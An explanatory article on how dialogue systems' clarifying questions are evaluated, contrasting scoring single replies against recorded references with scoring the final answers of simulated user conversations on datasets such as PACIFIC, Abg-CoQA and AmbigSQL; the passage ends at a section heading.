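# Evaluating clarifying questions with simulated conversations or with single reference replies

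## What a clarifying question is and what there is to score

A clarifying question is one that a dialogue system asks because the user's request has more than one reasonable reading. "Dialogue system" here means any program that helps people by conversing with them, whether it books flights or answers questions about a spreadsheet. Users leave things out, as people do when they talk to each other. A search engine can show links for several readings at once, but a dialogue system normally gives one reply. For that reason, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021) argue in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* that a system should ask when a request is ambiguous rather than risk a wrong answer.

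Researchers have two main ways of measuring how well a system asks clarifying questions. They can stop a stored conversation where the system has to speak and compare its reply with the recorded one, called the reference reply. Or they can have a second program play the user, answer whatever the system asks, and then score the system's final answer. The choice matters because the two scores do not always favour the same system and neither test involves a real user.

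The example throughout is a question from someone reading a set of company accounts: "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?" IMFT is IM Flash Technologies, LLC (Micron, 2018). The accounts list total liabilities of $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) put the question to two versions of the same small language model, each trained on 50 conversations but by different methods. One version answered $909. The other asked "Which year are you asking about?", got the reply "2018", and correctly answered $1,305.

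The $909 figure is correct for 2019. A user who meant that year would have been satisfied, and would have had the answer one turn sooner than if the system had asked a clarifying question. The answer is wrong only because this user wanted 2018, which no one could have told from the request.

The reply could also have given both years instead of guessing or asking. The later conference version of *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this overhedging and warns that it can overload the user. Its example is a request for a lender's "recorded investment" in the Americas, where the table has one figure for leases and another for loans. The user might want either figure, both, or their average. A hedged reply with two numbers does little harm, and for IMFT it would arguably have been the best reply, but the list of possible answers grows quickly when a request leaves out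 more than one thing.

### Whether to ask, what to ask, and using the reply

The IMFT exchange calls on three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

The system has to decide whether to ask. The version that answered $909 failed by not asking. A system can also fail by asking when the request is already clear, for instance when the user has said "in 2018". Most datasets treat this as a yes-or-no decision, which requires a cutoff because the need for clarification varies by degree. Aliannejadi and colleagues had annotators grade requests from 1 (little or no need for clarification) to 4 (highly ambiguous). "What is average charitable donation?" got a 1, "How to prepare for the GMAT?" a 2, and "I'm looking for information on worm" a 4.

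A system also has to decide what to ask. Answering the IMFT request with "Which company do you mean?" would not move the conversation forward. *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the dataset containing the IMFT request, reports a case where its model was right to ask a question but asked the wrong one. A user asked for the total long-term debt due, and the model asked which year, while the reference reply asked which period of payments the user meant.

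Clarifying questions about the right point can take several forms. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Abg-CoQA*, classified 50 clarifying questions written by people and found that 47% checked a guess, 43% offered a choice and 10% were open. For IMFT these would be "Do you mean 2019?", "2018 or 2019?" and "Which year?". Because the table has only two years, an honest reply to any of them identifies the year.

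After asking, the system has to use the reply. Guo and colleagues found that their models often could not do this, though it can be as simple as reading the other column after the user replies "2018". In one conversation, the clarifying question was whether the user meant the first of two books, and the models answered "green" whether the user said yes or said no, the second. Those were 2021 models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Still, an evaluation that scores only the question would miss this failure.

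Whether a system's final answer is right also depends on skills other than clarification. Deng and colleagues examined 100 of their own model's errors. In 18, the model had misjudged whether to ask (11 times it answered when it should have asked, and 7 times the reverse), and in 7 it had asked the wrong question. In most of the other 75, it had picked the wrong figures out of the document, missed some, or combined them wrongly. A wrong final answer is therefore weak evidence that a system clarifies badly, since the system may just be bad at reading tables.

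A turn-level score measures one reply, so it tests these abilities one turn at a time. A trajectory-level score measures the final answer, which depends on all of these abilities and on table reading.

### Prompt, reference reply, action and goal

Chen and colleagues describe each point in a stored conversation where the system has to speak with four items.

- *p*, the prompt, is everything the system gets to see: its instructions, the table or passage or database layout, the earlier turns, and the user's latest request.
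- *r*, the reference reply, is what the dataset has the system say next.
- *a*, the action, is the type of that reply, which in all their experiments is either "ask" or "answer".
- *g*, the goal, is the correct answer to the user's original request once any clarification is over.

Here is the IMFT request in this notation, next to the same request with the year put in:

| | Year left out | Year included |
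|---|---|---|
| *p* | table, earlier turns, "What were the total liabilities of IMFT?" | the same, with "in 2018" added |
| *r* | "Which year are you asking about?" | $1,305 |
| *a* | ask | answer |
| *g* | $1,305 | $1,305 |

When the request is clear, the first correct reply is also the final answer, so *g* equals *r*. When the request is ambiguous, *r* is a question and *g* is the answer that follows the user's reply. Turn-level scoring compares the system's reply with *r* (or with *a*, if only the decision to ask is being scored), and trajectory-level scoring compares the end of the conversation with *g*.

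When the system answers a clear request at once, the turn-level and trajectory-level comparisons are the same. They can differ if the system asks a needless question instead. The reply then counts as a miss at the turn level, but the trajectory-level score depends on the answer at the end of the conversation, which may well be right.

The earlier turns inside *p* are the recorded history, so every system is given the same past, including replies it would never have given. Because only two actions are available, a reply that gives both years counts as an answer, just like the bare guess of $909. Chen and colleagues note that the method would extend to more actions, but none of their three datasets has more than two.

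### The three datasets

PACIFIC is a set of 2,757 conversations about company accounts, each tied to a financial table and the text around it. Deng and colleagues built it from TAT-QA, an existing collection of questions that experts had written and answered. Pairs of postgraduate students in finance and similar subjects turned these questions into dialogues. The student playing the user linked related questions, shortened them the way people do in conversation ("How about that for EMEA?"), and made some ambiguous by deleting one item. The student playing the system then used one of several templates to ask about the deleted item, and the user's next turn supplied it. For example, one original question concerned the average recorded investment in lease and loan receivables. The student playing the user deleted the receivables, the student playing the system asked "What kind of recorded investment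 are you asking about?", and the user's next turn restored them.

Of the 19,008 system turns in PACIFIC, 2,462 (13.0%) are clarifying questions. The rest are answers, of which 9,208 consist of words or figures copied from the document, 6,961 need arithmetic and 377 are counts.

Building the data this way has a large advantage: every ambiguous request began as a complete one, so its goal was recorded before anyone made it ambiguous. The drawback is that the ambiguity is very regular, with exactly one thing missing each time. Deng and colleagues chose this to keep the clarifying questions objective, and they acknowledge that real requests may lack several things. Nearly all the recorded questions are open "which" or "what kind" questions, a form that the people in Guo and colleagues' sample used only a tenth of the time.

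The questions in Abg-CoQA are about passages of text instead of tables. Guo and colleagues took 8,615 questions on 3,968 passages (children's stories, literature, school exams, news and Wikipedia) from CoQA, a dataset of conversations in which one person questions another about a text. Crowd workers judged 994 of the questions (11.5%) ambiguous, and for each of these they wrote a clarifying question, the replies a user might give, and a separate answer for each reply. In one conversation about the film *Out of Africa*, the user asks "What did she do?", and the clarifying question is whether "she" means Meryl Streep or her character. One reply leads to an answer about an acting career, the other to one about a coffee plantation.

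Ambiguous requests in Abg-CoQA usually have more than one goal. About 74% have two possible replies on record, and 15% have more. Chen and colleagues run a system once against each goal so that it cannot do well just by guessing the one interpretation that happens to be preferred in the dataset.

Some of the ambiguity comes from how Guo and colleagues prepared the data. They showed the workers only the last turn or two of each conversation, and they favoured questions that a trained model got right with the whole conversation and wrong with the shortened one. Someone who had followed the conversation from the start might have found many of these questions clear. The workers also agreed only weakly on which questions were ambiguous. When two of them judged the same 68 questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the clarifying questions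 seem to reduce the ambiguity, since the overlap between different people's answers was 65.3% without the clarification and, on another sample, 75.2% with it.

Guo and colleagues set three tasks in the original Abg-CoQA benchmark: detecting the ambiguity, writing the clarifying question, and answering after the reply. These are the three abilities above, each scored separately on recorded material. Chen and colleagues understate this when they write that the benchmark only requires systems to give answers.

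Chen and colleagues created AmbigSQL, in which the user wants information from a database and the correct answer is a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. They first looked at CoSQL, an existing set of similar conversations, and found its clarifying questions unreliable. In one conversation, the system's turn is "You should ask at least 3 questions", apparently left over from the instructions to the crowd workers.

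They began with Spider, a collection of clear requests paired with correct queries, and had a language model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, rewrite each request to be vague about which information the user wants, which people or things it concerns, or how to present the results. For example, "How many singers do we have?" became "Tell me about the singers." The model also wrote a clarifying question for each vague request. In the recorded conversation, the vague request is followed by the clarifying question, the original request as the user's reply, and the query that counts the singers. Every clear request is paired with a vague version, with 1,034 pairs in the test set, so exactly half of the requests call for a question. In the other two datasets, a system that never asked anything would be right most of the time.

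Chen and colleagues checked that the vague requests lower accuracy. Gemini Ultra wrote a query that returned the right result 31.2% of the time when given only the vague request, and 77.0% of the time when also given the recorded clarification. Most of that gain probably has little to do with the clarifying question itself. The user's recorded reply is the whole original request, so the second test comes close to giving the model the clear version from Spider.

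### Simulated users

The "2018" in the IMFT exchange came from a simulated user, a program that plays the user and answers the system's questions. The program is now usually a language model. The resulting conversation, from the user's request to the system's final answer, is called a simulated trajectory.

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a simulator as drawing the user's next utterance from a probability distribution that depends on the conversation so far and a description of that user. For clarifying questions, the description has to include the user's goal or something close to it, because otherwise the simulator would have no basis for answering 2018 rather than 2019.

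Developers of spoken dialogue systems, such as those that take telephone bookings, used simulated users long before large language models existed. The older simulators were statistical models of what users say, and developers had to train each one on recorded user turns, usually for a single kind of task. A language model can simulate a user with only a prompt. Chen and colleagues gave theirs three hand-written examples for each of two jobs, working out from the stored conversation what the user wanted and then replying as that user.

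## Scoring one reply against a recorded reply

Turn-level scoring is the older of the two methods. It uses no simulated user, so nobody answers the system's questions. A program scores each reply separately, either against the reference reply or only on its type (ask or answer), and the evaluator averages the scores.

### Counting shared words

For short answers, the usual comparison counts shared words. *SQuAD* (2016), a large collection of reading-comprehension questions, popularised the recipe. A program removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", treats each text as an unordered bag of words (called tokens), and counts the tokens that the two texts share. Precision is the shared tokens as a fraction of the reply, and recall is the shared tokens as a fraction of the reference. F1 combines them:

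F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × shared tokens ÷ (tokens in reply + tokens in reference)

If a dataset has several reference answers, the reply gets its best score against any of them.

Plain token F1 can give a high score to an answer with the wrong number. For example, if the reference were "Total liabilities were $1,305" and a system replied "Total liabilities were $909" (both invented), three of the four tokens would match, so the wrong answer would score 0.75. *DROP* (2019), a benchmark whose questions need counting and arithmetic, fixed this by setting F1 to 0 whenever the numbers do not match. If an answer has several parts, the metric pairs them with the parts of the reference and averages the scores. Deng and colleagues used this version, usually called DROP F1, as a main metric for PACIFIC.

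The number rule does not help correct answers that are longer than the reference. PACIFIC's reference for the IMFT request, once the user has given the year, is "$1,305". A system that wrote "Total liabilities were $1,305" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/4, which gives an F1 of 0.40. People lose points this way too. On SQuAD they scored 86.8 out of 100, mostly because they included or left out inessential words, and on PACIFIC human experts scored 92.1. It is therefore better to compare a system's F1 with the human score than with 100.

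*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) still scores answers by token overlap on both PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA. Token overlap suits clarifying questions less well than answers, as some invented replies to the IMFT request show. The reference reply is "Which year are you asking about?", which has six tokens.

| System's question (invented) | Shared tokens | F1 | Would an honest reply settle the year? |
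|---|---|---|---|
| "Which year are you asking about?" | 6 | 1.00 | yes |
| "Which company are you asking about?" | 5 | 0.83 | no |
| "Do you mean 2018 or 2019?" | 1 | 0.17 | yes |
| "For what fiscal period?" | 0 | 0.00 | yes |

The useless question comes second because PACIFIC's recorded questions nearly all follow the same few templates, so any question in that style shares most of its words with the others. Real systems can also score well this way. In the PACIFIC error described earlier, the model asked "Which year are you asking about?" and the reference was "Which period of payments due are you asking about?". Deng and colleagues count that question as a failure to clarify, yet five shared tokens give it an F1 of 0.67. In their experiments, a baseline that filled in a question template scored 72.8 on token F1 but matched the recorded question exactly only 33.2% of the time. They attribute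 the high scores to the similar phrasing of the questions.

### Comparing meanings

Word overlap marks a correct answer wrong if it shares no words with the reference. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) had people judge the similarity of pairs of answers in English and German. Metrics built on recent language models agreed with those judgements much better than word overlap did.

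Chen and colleagues use a metric of this family on Abg-CoQA, where answers are phrases and sentences with no arithmetic. A model called SentenceBERT turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Treating the two lists as vectors *u* and *v*, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

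The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. On this measure, "For what fiscal period?" should no longer score zero against "Which year are you asking about?".

Unrelated texts do not score zero either. *RECOM* (2026) tested BERTScore, a related metric that compares embeddings word by word, on answers to questions from Reddit. Genuine answers scored between 85.3% and 86.6%, while answers shuffled so that each was compared with the wrong reference scored 84.2%. The score for unrelated texts differs between metrics, so these figures do not carry over to SentenceBERT, but its scores also need such a baseline. The best turn-level similarity in Chen and colleagues' Abg-CoQA results is 77.2, which is hard to interpret without knowing what a random reply would score.

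Embeddings probably do not solve the problem of "Which company are you asking about?" either, because it has the same form and purpose as the reference and differs only in the word that matters. Two recent papers check the content of the question directly. *CLAIM* (2026) reports embedding similarity alongside a second score, for which a separate language model judges whether the question is about the right missing item. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) scores the options that a question offers instead of similarity. Precision is the share of offered options that are correct, and recall is the share of correct options that the question offers. For IMFT the correct options are 2018 and 2019, so "2017 or 2018?" would get one half on each.

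These scores better reflect what matters to the user. But they require a language model to judge every question (the option scores need four separate prompts), so the result depends on that model as well as on the system.

### Scoring the decision to ask

The simplest turn-level score is action accuracy, the share of turns on which the system correctly chose to ask or to answer, regardless of wording. A program first has to label each reply as a question or an answer. Chen and colleagues do this by giving Gemini Ultra ten labelled examples. This labelling is much easier than judging whether the request was ambiguous.

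Accuracy is misleading when one action is much more common than the other. If 15 of 100 turns are ambiguous, a system that never asks a clarifying question is still right on the 85 clear turns, so its accuracy is 0.85.

The remedy is to compute an F1 for each action and combine the two. For "ask", precision is the share of the system's questions that came on ambiguous turns, and recall is the share of ambiguous turns on which it asked. The system that never asks has an F1 of 0 for "ask". For "answer", its precision is 85/100 and its recall is 85/85, so its F1 is 2 × 0.85 × 1 ÷ 1.85 = 0.92.

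Weighted F1 averages the two in proportion to how often each action is the correct one, which gives 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.78. Macro F1 weights them equally, which gives (0.92 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.46. Of the three figures, only macro F1 reflects how poorly the system clarifies. The table compares this system with a second invented one that asks on 12 of the 15 ambiguous turns but also asks 13 needless questions.

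| | Never asks | Asks 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous turns handled correctly | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Clear turns handled correctly | 85 of 85 | 72 of 85 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| F1 for "ask" | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| F1 for "answer" | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Macro F1 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

By accuracy, the system that never asks is slightly better.

Chen and colleagues got a result close to the first column when they gave Gemini Ultra ten example conversations from PACIFIC and tested it on the validation set. Its accuracy was 84.5, its weighted F1 77.9 and its macro F1 49.4. Deng and colleagues count 320 clarifying questions among the 1,982 system turns in that set, so a system that never asked one would score only slightly lower, at 83.9, 76.5 and 45.6.

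If Chen and colleagues scored all 1,982 turns, only one set of counts fits all three scores, with Gemini Ultra asking on 12 of the 320 ambiguous turns and on none of the clear ones. It seems to have been very reluctant to ask rather than confused about when to. A much smaller model that they trained on 50 conversations scored only 2.2 points higher on accuracy (86.7) but almost 20 points higher on macro F1 (69.0).

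Abg-CoQA is even more lopsided. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) counts 123 ambiguous and 932 clear requests in its test set, so a system that never asks would have an accuracy of 88.3. Chen and colleagues report 13 combinations of model and method on this dataset, and the highest accuracy is 88.0. One of the systems with that accuracy has a weighted F1 of 82.7 and a macro F1 of 46.8, while never asking would give 82.9 and 46.9. After training, that model apparently hardly ever asks, or asks at the wrong times.

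Looking at ambiguous and clear turns separately avoids most of this. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) does so for two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on PACIFIC. Before training on the dataset, the models answered almost everything directly, so they were accurate on clear turns but scored close to zero on ambiguous ones. After training, they asked a clarifying question on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns and lost only one or two points on the clear ones.

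The same imbalance affects the scores for content. On PACIFIC's validation set, a system that read every table perfectly but never asked a question would get a turn-level F1 of about 84, because it would lose only the 16% of turns that call for a question. Deng and colleagues' best model scored 72.6. A change in turn-level F1 can therefore come almost entirely from reading tables better or worse.

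All these action scores also depend on how reliable the labels are. Aliannejadi and colleagues had two annotators grade how much each request needed clarification, and the annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78, compared with the 0.26 that Guo and colleagues found for Abg-CoQA. The requests were short and self-contained, which probably made them easier to grade than questions from the middle of a conversation.

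### One reference question where several would do

An ambiguous request often has more than one good clarifying question, but most datasets record only one. The low scores for "Do you mean 2018 or 2019?" and "For what fiscal period?" are a mild case of this problem, because both questions are about the same thing as the reference and a better metric could detect that.

Comparing a reply with the reference fails when the system asks about a different detail that also needs settling. Suppose the user had asked, "What were IMFT's liabilities?" (again invented). The accounts list current liabilities and total liabilities, each for two years. "Which year?" and "Current or total?" are equally sensible questions, and each leaves the other detail unknown. If the recorded reply is the first, the second gets no credit for word overlap, and a judge who checks whether it asks for the same missing item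 would reject it too. PACIFIC mostly avoids this problem because each of its ambiguous requests lacks exactly one item.

Recording more questions helps. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) has the system generate several clarifying questions for each request, compares each with every recorded question by BERTScore, and keeps the highest score. Taking the best match among the recorded questions is fair, because a system should not lose points for picking one good question over another. Taking the best of the system's own questions is more generous than real use, where a user normally sees only one.

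The opposite error is to give credit for a question that does not lead to the right answer. If a system asks "Which year are you asking about?", word for word as in the record, is told "2018", and answers $909, its question scores a perfect 1.00 although the user gets the wrong figure. Even when Su and Healey's trained models correctly chose to ask, they gave the right final answer only 28% and 18% of the time, partly because they had asked about the wrong thing.

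PACIFIC also scores the answer after the clarification, since the user's "2018" opens a new turn with its own reference, but it scores each turn independently. A system that asks well and then misreads the table gets 1 for the question and 0 for the answer. A system that guesses $909 straight away gets 0 for the first turn. It then receives the recorded question and the recorded "2018", reads the right column, and gets 1. Both systems average 0.5, but neither average measures the outcome of a real conversation with a user. Chen and colleagues note more generally that PACIFIC's official score does not require a system to reach the right answer after its own clarifying question.

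Abg-CoQA has the opposite gap. Its answering task supplies the clarifying question, and Guo and colleagues scored question writing separately with BLEU, a word-overlap metric. Neither dataset's original scoring evaluates the answer a system gives after asking its own question.

### What the record cannot contain

A recorded conversation contains a reply only to the question that was asked. If a system asks "Current or total?" where the record has "Which year?", the user's recorded reply, "2018", does not answer the system's question. The evaluator can score that question but cannot find out how the conversation would have continued.

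One solution is to collect many questions in advance, with an answer to each. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, did this for web search in a dataset called Qulac. They noted that nobody can collect human answers to every question a system might ask, so they had the system choose from a fixed list, called a question bank. They started with 198 search topics, each with several things a user might want from it, 762 in all. Crowd workers wrote clarifying questions for each topic, and other workers answered every question once for each thing a user might want. Two users who both type "dinosaur" can therefore give different answers to the same question. Qulac contains over 10,000 question-answer pairs.

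Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues later extended Qulac into ClariQ, which has 3,304 questions on 298 topics. They score a system's choice in two ways. The first is recall, the share of the bank's questions on the user's topic that the system ranks in its top 30. The best model reached 87%. The second is to add the chosen question and its stored answer to the user's request, run a search, and check how high the relevant documents rank. Their main measure for this, nDCG@3, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents among the first three results. Always picking the best question in the bank gave 0.211, asking nothing gave 0.113, and always picking the worst gave 0.010. The trained models scored between 0.111 and 0.127, at best slightly better than asking nothing.

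This second score comes closer to judging a question by its result, and the replies come from people. But it only works for systems that choose their questions from the bank. A current language model writes its own, and a question like "Would you like his biography or his tour dates?" has no entry there. Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation*, argue for simulated users on these grounds, and also because the stored answers don't depend on anything said earlier, which restricts the method to a single exchange.

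### Everyone gets the same past

With recorded history, a system never has to live with its own earlier mistakes, as it would in real use.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from ordinary question answering. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD, four models that were strong at the time. The models answered questions about a passage by copying part of it, or declined to answer. They could not ask the user anything, so the study is not about clarification. In each conversation, a crowd worker who could not see the passage asked a model 8 to 12 questions, then read the passage and marked the answers. Two more workers checked the marks. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

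Li and colleagues compared the results with those of the usual static test, which takes both its questions and the answers in earlier turns from recorded conversations. They also ran a version that kept the recorded questions but replaced the recorded answers with the model's own.

| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static test, recorded answers as history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
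| Static test, model's own answers as history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Conversations with people (accuracy, %) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

The F1 and accuracy columns are on different scales, so only the models' rankings can be compared. GraphFlow ranked above BERT on the static test, but people ranked BERT higher. ExCorD was also clearly ahead of HAM on the static test, but people found them equally good.

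The reversal is small (1.6 points in the human evaluation) and comes partly from the mix of questions. GraphFlow was poor at recognising questions that the passage could not answer. These made up about a third of the questions people asked the other three models, but only a fifth of those in the recorded conversations. On answerable questions alone, people preferred GraphFlow to BERT, which matches the static test's ranking. But the mix was itself a result of real interaction, since people who got a poor answer had less to follow up on and asked vaguer questions.

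Using each model's own answers as history ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but some of the recorded questions no longer fit the conversation. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD by hand and found that 23% of the recorded questions had become invalid. In one conversation, the user asks for the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb. The recorded answer is "Punch in the Face", and the next recorded question is "How did it fare?". ExCorD did not answer the first question, so "it" referred to nothing. Dangling references like this made up 44% of the invalid questions, another 39% did not fit the flow of the conversation, and in the remaining 17% the correct answer had changed.

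Li and colleagues then used a program to detect dangling references and replace them with names. This brought the static test's results closer to people's judgments for most pairs of models. Still, no automatic method matched people's choice of the better of two models on more than 70% of passages.

This kind of repair would probably cause more problems for clarification than for question answering. There, a user's next question often makes sense whatever the system said. After a clarifying question, the user replies to that question, so if the system had asked a different one, the recorded reply would almost never fit.

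A recorded history can also help or hurt more recent models. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared models that wrote their own side of a long conversation with the same models given a history written by GPT-5.5. When the task was to remember an easily missed condition from early on, the supplied history helped because GPT-5.5's replies had restated the condition. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters kept only the user's turns. On another kind of task, most models did better with a supplied history, with or without the assistant's replies, which suggests that their own earlier statements had misled them. A weaker history could help little or reintroduce errors. A score with recorded history therefore depends partly on who wrote the history, and records written by careful annotators, as in PACIFIC, probably make systems look better than they are.

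### The case for turn-level scoring

Scoring one reply against a recorded reply still has advantages that a simulated conversation cannot match for a developer who changes a system every day.

Scoring one reply against a recorded reply takes little compute. For PACIFIC's validation set, the system generates 1,982 replies, and word overlap can then be calculated without another model. A simulated conversation requires further replies from the system and at least one call to a second model for every question the system asks.

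Scoring against a recorded reply is also repeatable. Every system faces the same requests with the same history, and anyone who has the replies can recompute the score exactly. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, uses stored conversations for this reason. It rejects the option of letting each model build its own conversation against pre-recorded user turns, because one divergent reply can make the user's next turn meaningless. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) notes that a live examiner can adapt to what the system says, but each system then gets a different history, which makes fine comparisons difficult. If two versions of a system differ by one point, the difference may come from the conversations rather than the systems.

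Scoring against a recorded reply also avoids errors from a simulated user, which can volunteer the year when the system asked about something else, or misunderstand a good question. Either will change the score. Scoring a PACIFIC reply by DROP F1 needs no second model. Chen and colleagues' setup does use one to label replies for action accuracy, but that model is unlikely to err in deciding whether "Which year are you asking about?" is a question.

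The best argument for scoring single replies is that it shows where an error occurred. If a simulated conversation about IMFT ends in the wrong answer, $909, the system may have failed to ask, asked about the wrong thing, or received the answer "2018" and read the wrong column. With a stored conversation, an evaluator can separately test whether the system asks, whether it asks about the year, and whether it finds $1,305 when given the year. Because the history is correct each time, a mistake at one turn does not affect the next. That effect can be large. In Li and colleagues' study, replacing recorded answers with the models' own lowered F1 by between 6.5 and 15.3 points, and nobody could tell from the lower score alone how much of the drop came from new mistakes, earlier mistakes, or questions that no longer made sense.

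There is a little evidence that automatic scores can also rank systems correctly. For ClariQ, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues ran their two best models in conversations of several turns and had crowd workers compare 120 pairs of dialogues. The workers preferred the clarifying questions of the model with the better automatic score 56% of the time. With 120 pairs, a result that close to 50% could easily be chance, and even an uninformative score would rank two models correctly about half the time.

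This method works best for judging whether a model correctly decides when to ask a clarifying question. The model makes that decision before the user responds, so scoring it doesn't require the user's response or depend on how the question is worded. If the labels are sound, separate scores for ambiguous and clear turns measure the decision directly. A simulated conversation measures it only through the final answer, so a model that guesses the right year gets the same score as one that asks a good question.

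## Running a simulated trajectory and scoring where it ends

A simulated trajectory continues until the system gives an answer, which the evaluator then scores, whereas a turn-level evaluation stops after the system's first reply.

### The loop

Chen and colleagues do the following for each request in a test set:

1. The system gets the prompt *p* and produces a reply. This is a random sample from the replies it might give, so a second run could start differently.
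2. A classifier labels the reply "ask" or "answer". This is the same classifier as for action accuracy, and its prompt includes the table or passage and the earlier turns.
3. If the label is "ask", the simulated user replies to the question, and the system produces a new reply to the longer conversation.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the label is "answer".
5. A program compares that answer, written *g′*, with the goal *g*.

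For IMFT, the classifier labels the question about the year as "ask" and the system's next reply, "$1,305", as "answer", which ends the loop.

As printed, the algorithm would never stop once a system had asked a question, because it tests the first reply again on every pass. Chen and colleagues clearly meant the system to keep replying until it attempts an answer, as they explain in the text of the conference version.

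They use the same loop to train systems, except that in training they reject a reply of the wrong type before simulating anything. In evaluation, they simulate every conversation in which the system asks a question, even if the request was clear, so a system can still earn full marks after a needless question.

The classifier matters more here than it does for action accuracy. For example, a system might both answer and ask a question by replying "$909, or did you mean 2018?" to a user who means 2018. If the classifier labels the reply an answer, the conversation ends and the system is scored on a wrong guess. If it labels the reply a question, the simulated user says "2018" and the system can answer again. A real user could say "2018" in either case.

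### What the simulated user has to go on

Researchers have told the simulated user what it wants in three ways.

The most direct is a written description of what the user wants. Sekulić and colleagues did this in 2022 with USi, a simulated user for web search built on GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards. USi receives a description of the information need, the user's first query, the system's question and any earlier exchanges, and it generates the user's answer. In their notation,

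*a* = *f*(*cq* | *in*, *q*, *H*)

where *cq* is the clarifying question, *in* the information need, *q* the query and *H* the history. Earlier search simulators had picked a reply from a list of stored human answers, so USi was a step towards letting a system ask whatever it liked.

Sekulić and colleagues trained USi on the questions and answers in Qulac and ClariQ, which include a description of what the user wanted for each answer. They also trained it to distinguish the real answer from a decoy. When the real answer began with "yes", they tried to choose a decoy that began with "no", so that the model would learn to match its answers to the user's need, not just write fluently. Given the need "How do you treat severe angular cheilitis" and a question about whether the user wants a definition, USi replied "no i want to know about treatment".

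Two workers compared each of 230 USi answers with a human answer to the same question. Both found USi's more useful in 22% of pairs and both preferred the human's in 27%; in the rest they disagreed. They more often judged the human answers more natural (38% against 17%). Sekulić and colleagues also ran the search test used for ClariQ. On nDCG@5, which counts the first five results instead of three, the query scored 0.104 alone, 0.129 with USi's answer, and 0.131 with the human answer. This is a trajectory-level score for a very short conversation, with one question followed by one set of search results.

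A description rarely covers everything a system might ask. One of USi's needs was "What hobby stores carry trains". When the system asked about location, USi repeated that it wanted to know where to buy trains. When the system asked whether the hobby was for an adult, USi said yes, although nothing in the description says so. For IMFT, a description that includes the year would be enough to answer "Which year?" but not a question about currency.

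PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA have no such descriptions, so Chen and colleagues generate them. First, a language model reads the recorded conversation and lists what the user wanted to know. In one of their hand-written examples, the user asks about a company's pro forma revenue in 2019, then how it changed between 2018 and 2019, and then "How about that in pro forma net income?" The summary gives the last item in full, as the change in pro forma net income between 2018 and 2019. The same model then gets this list, the table and text, and the conversation so far, and writes the user's next turn.

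The simulated user gets the missing detail from the summary. In the IMFT conversation, the recorded user answered the recorded question with "2018", so a good summary would mention 2018. If the summariser left it out, the simulated user would have to guess the year, and the system could lose marks for a good question. The summary also lists details from the whole conversation, so the simulated user has to work out which one the system is asking about.

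Chen and colleagues prefer to give the simulated user a summary rather than the correct answer because a summary lets it respond more flexibly. For AmbigSQL, however, they put the target query itself in the prompt and instruct the simulated user to reply with a rephrased request that reflects it. In their example, the user asks "what is the county?" and the system asks whether the user wants a list of all the counties in the database. The simulated user replies that it is looking for the county of the Chico campus of California State University. The system had not asked about campuses or Chico, so a simulated user that has the target query can reveal information the question didn't ask for.

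### The trajectory-level score

With *N* requests and a metric *m*, the two scores are:

turn-level score = (1/*N*) × Σ *m*(*yᵢ*, *rᵢ*)

trajectory-level score = (1/*N*) × Σ *m*(*g′ᵢ*, *gᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* is the system's first reply to request *i*, *rᵢ* the reference reply, *g′ᵢ* the answer that ends the simulated trajectory, and *gᵢ* the goal. The metric is still DROP F1 for PACIFIC and embedding similarity for Abg-CoQA. For AmbigSQL, Chen and colleagues use what they call execution match, running the system's final query and checking whether it returns the same result as the correct query.

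The table applies both scores to some invented conversations about IMFT, in which the user wants 2018.

| System's first reply | Turn-level F1 | Simulated user | Final answer | Trajectory-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$909" | 0.00 | – | $909 | 0 |
| "Which year are you asking about?" | 1.00 | "2018" | $1,305 | 1 |
| "Which year are you asking about?" | 1.00 | "2018" | $909 | 0 |
| "For what fiscal period?" | 0.00 | "2018" | $1,305 | 1 |
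| "Which company are you asking about?" | 0.83 | "IMFT" | $909 | 0 |

The trajectory-level score is sensible in every row, including the last three, where word overlap fails. But in the last row this depends on the simulated user answering "IMFT" and not "IMFT, for 2018".

The trajectory-level score doesn't penalize extra questions. A system that asks five questions and then answers $1,305 scores the same as one that gives that answer after a single question, although five questions would annoy almost anyone. The evaluator has to count the questions separately or limit them.

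### Guessing against asking

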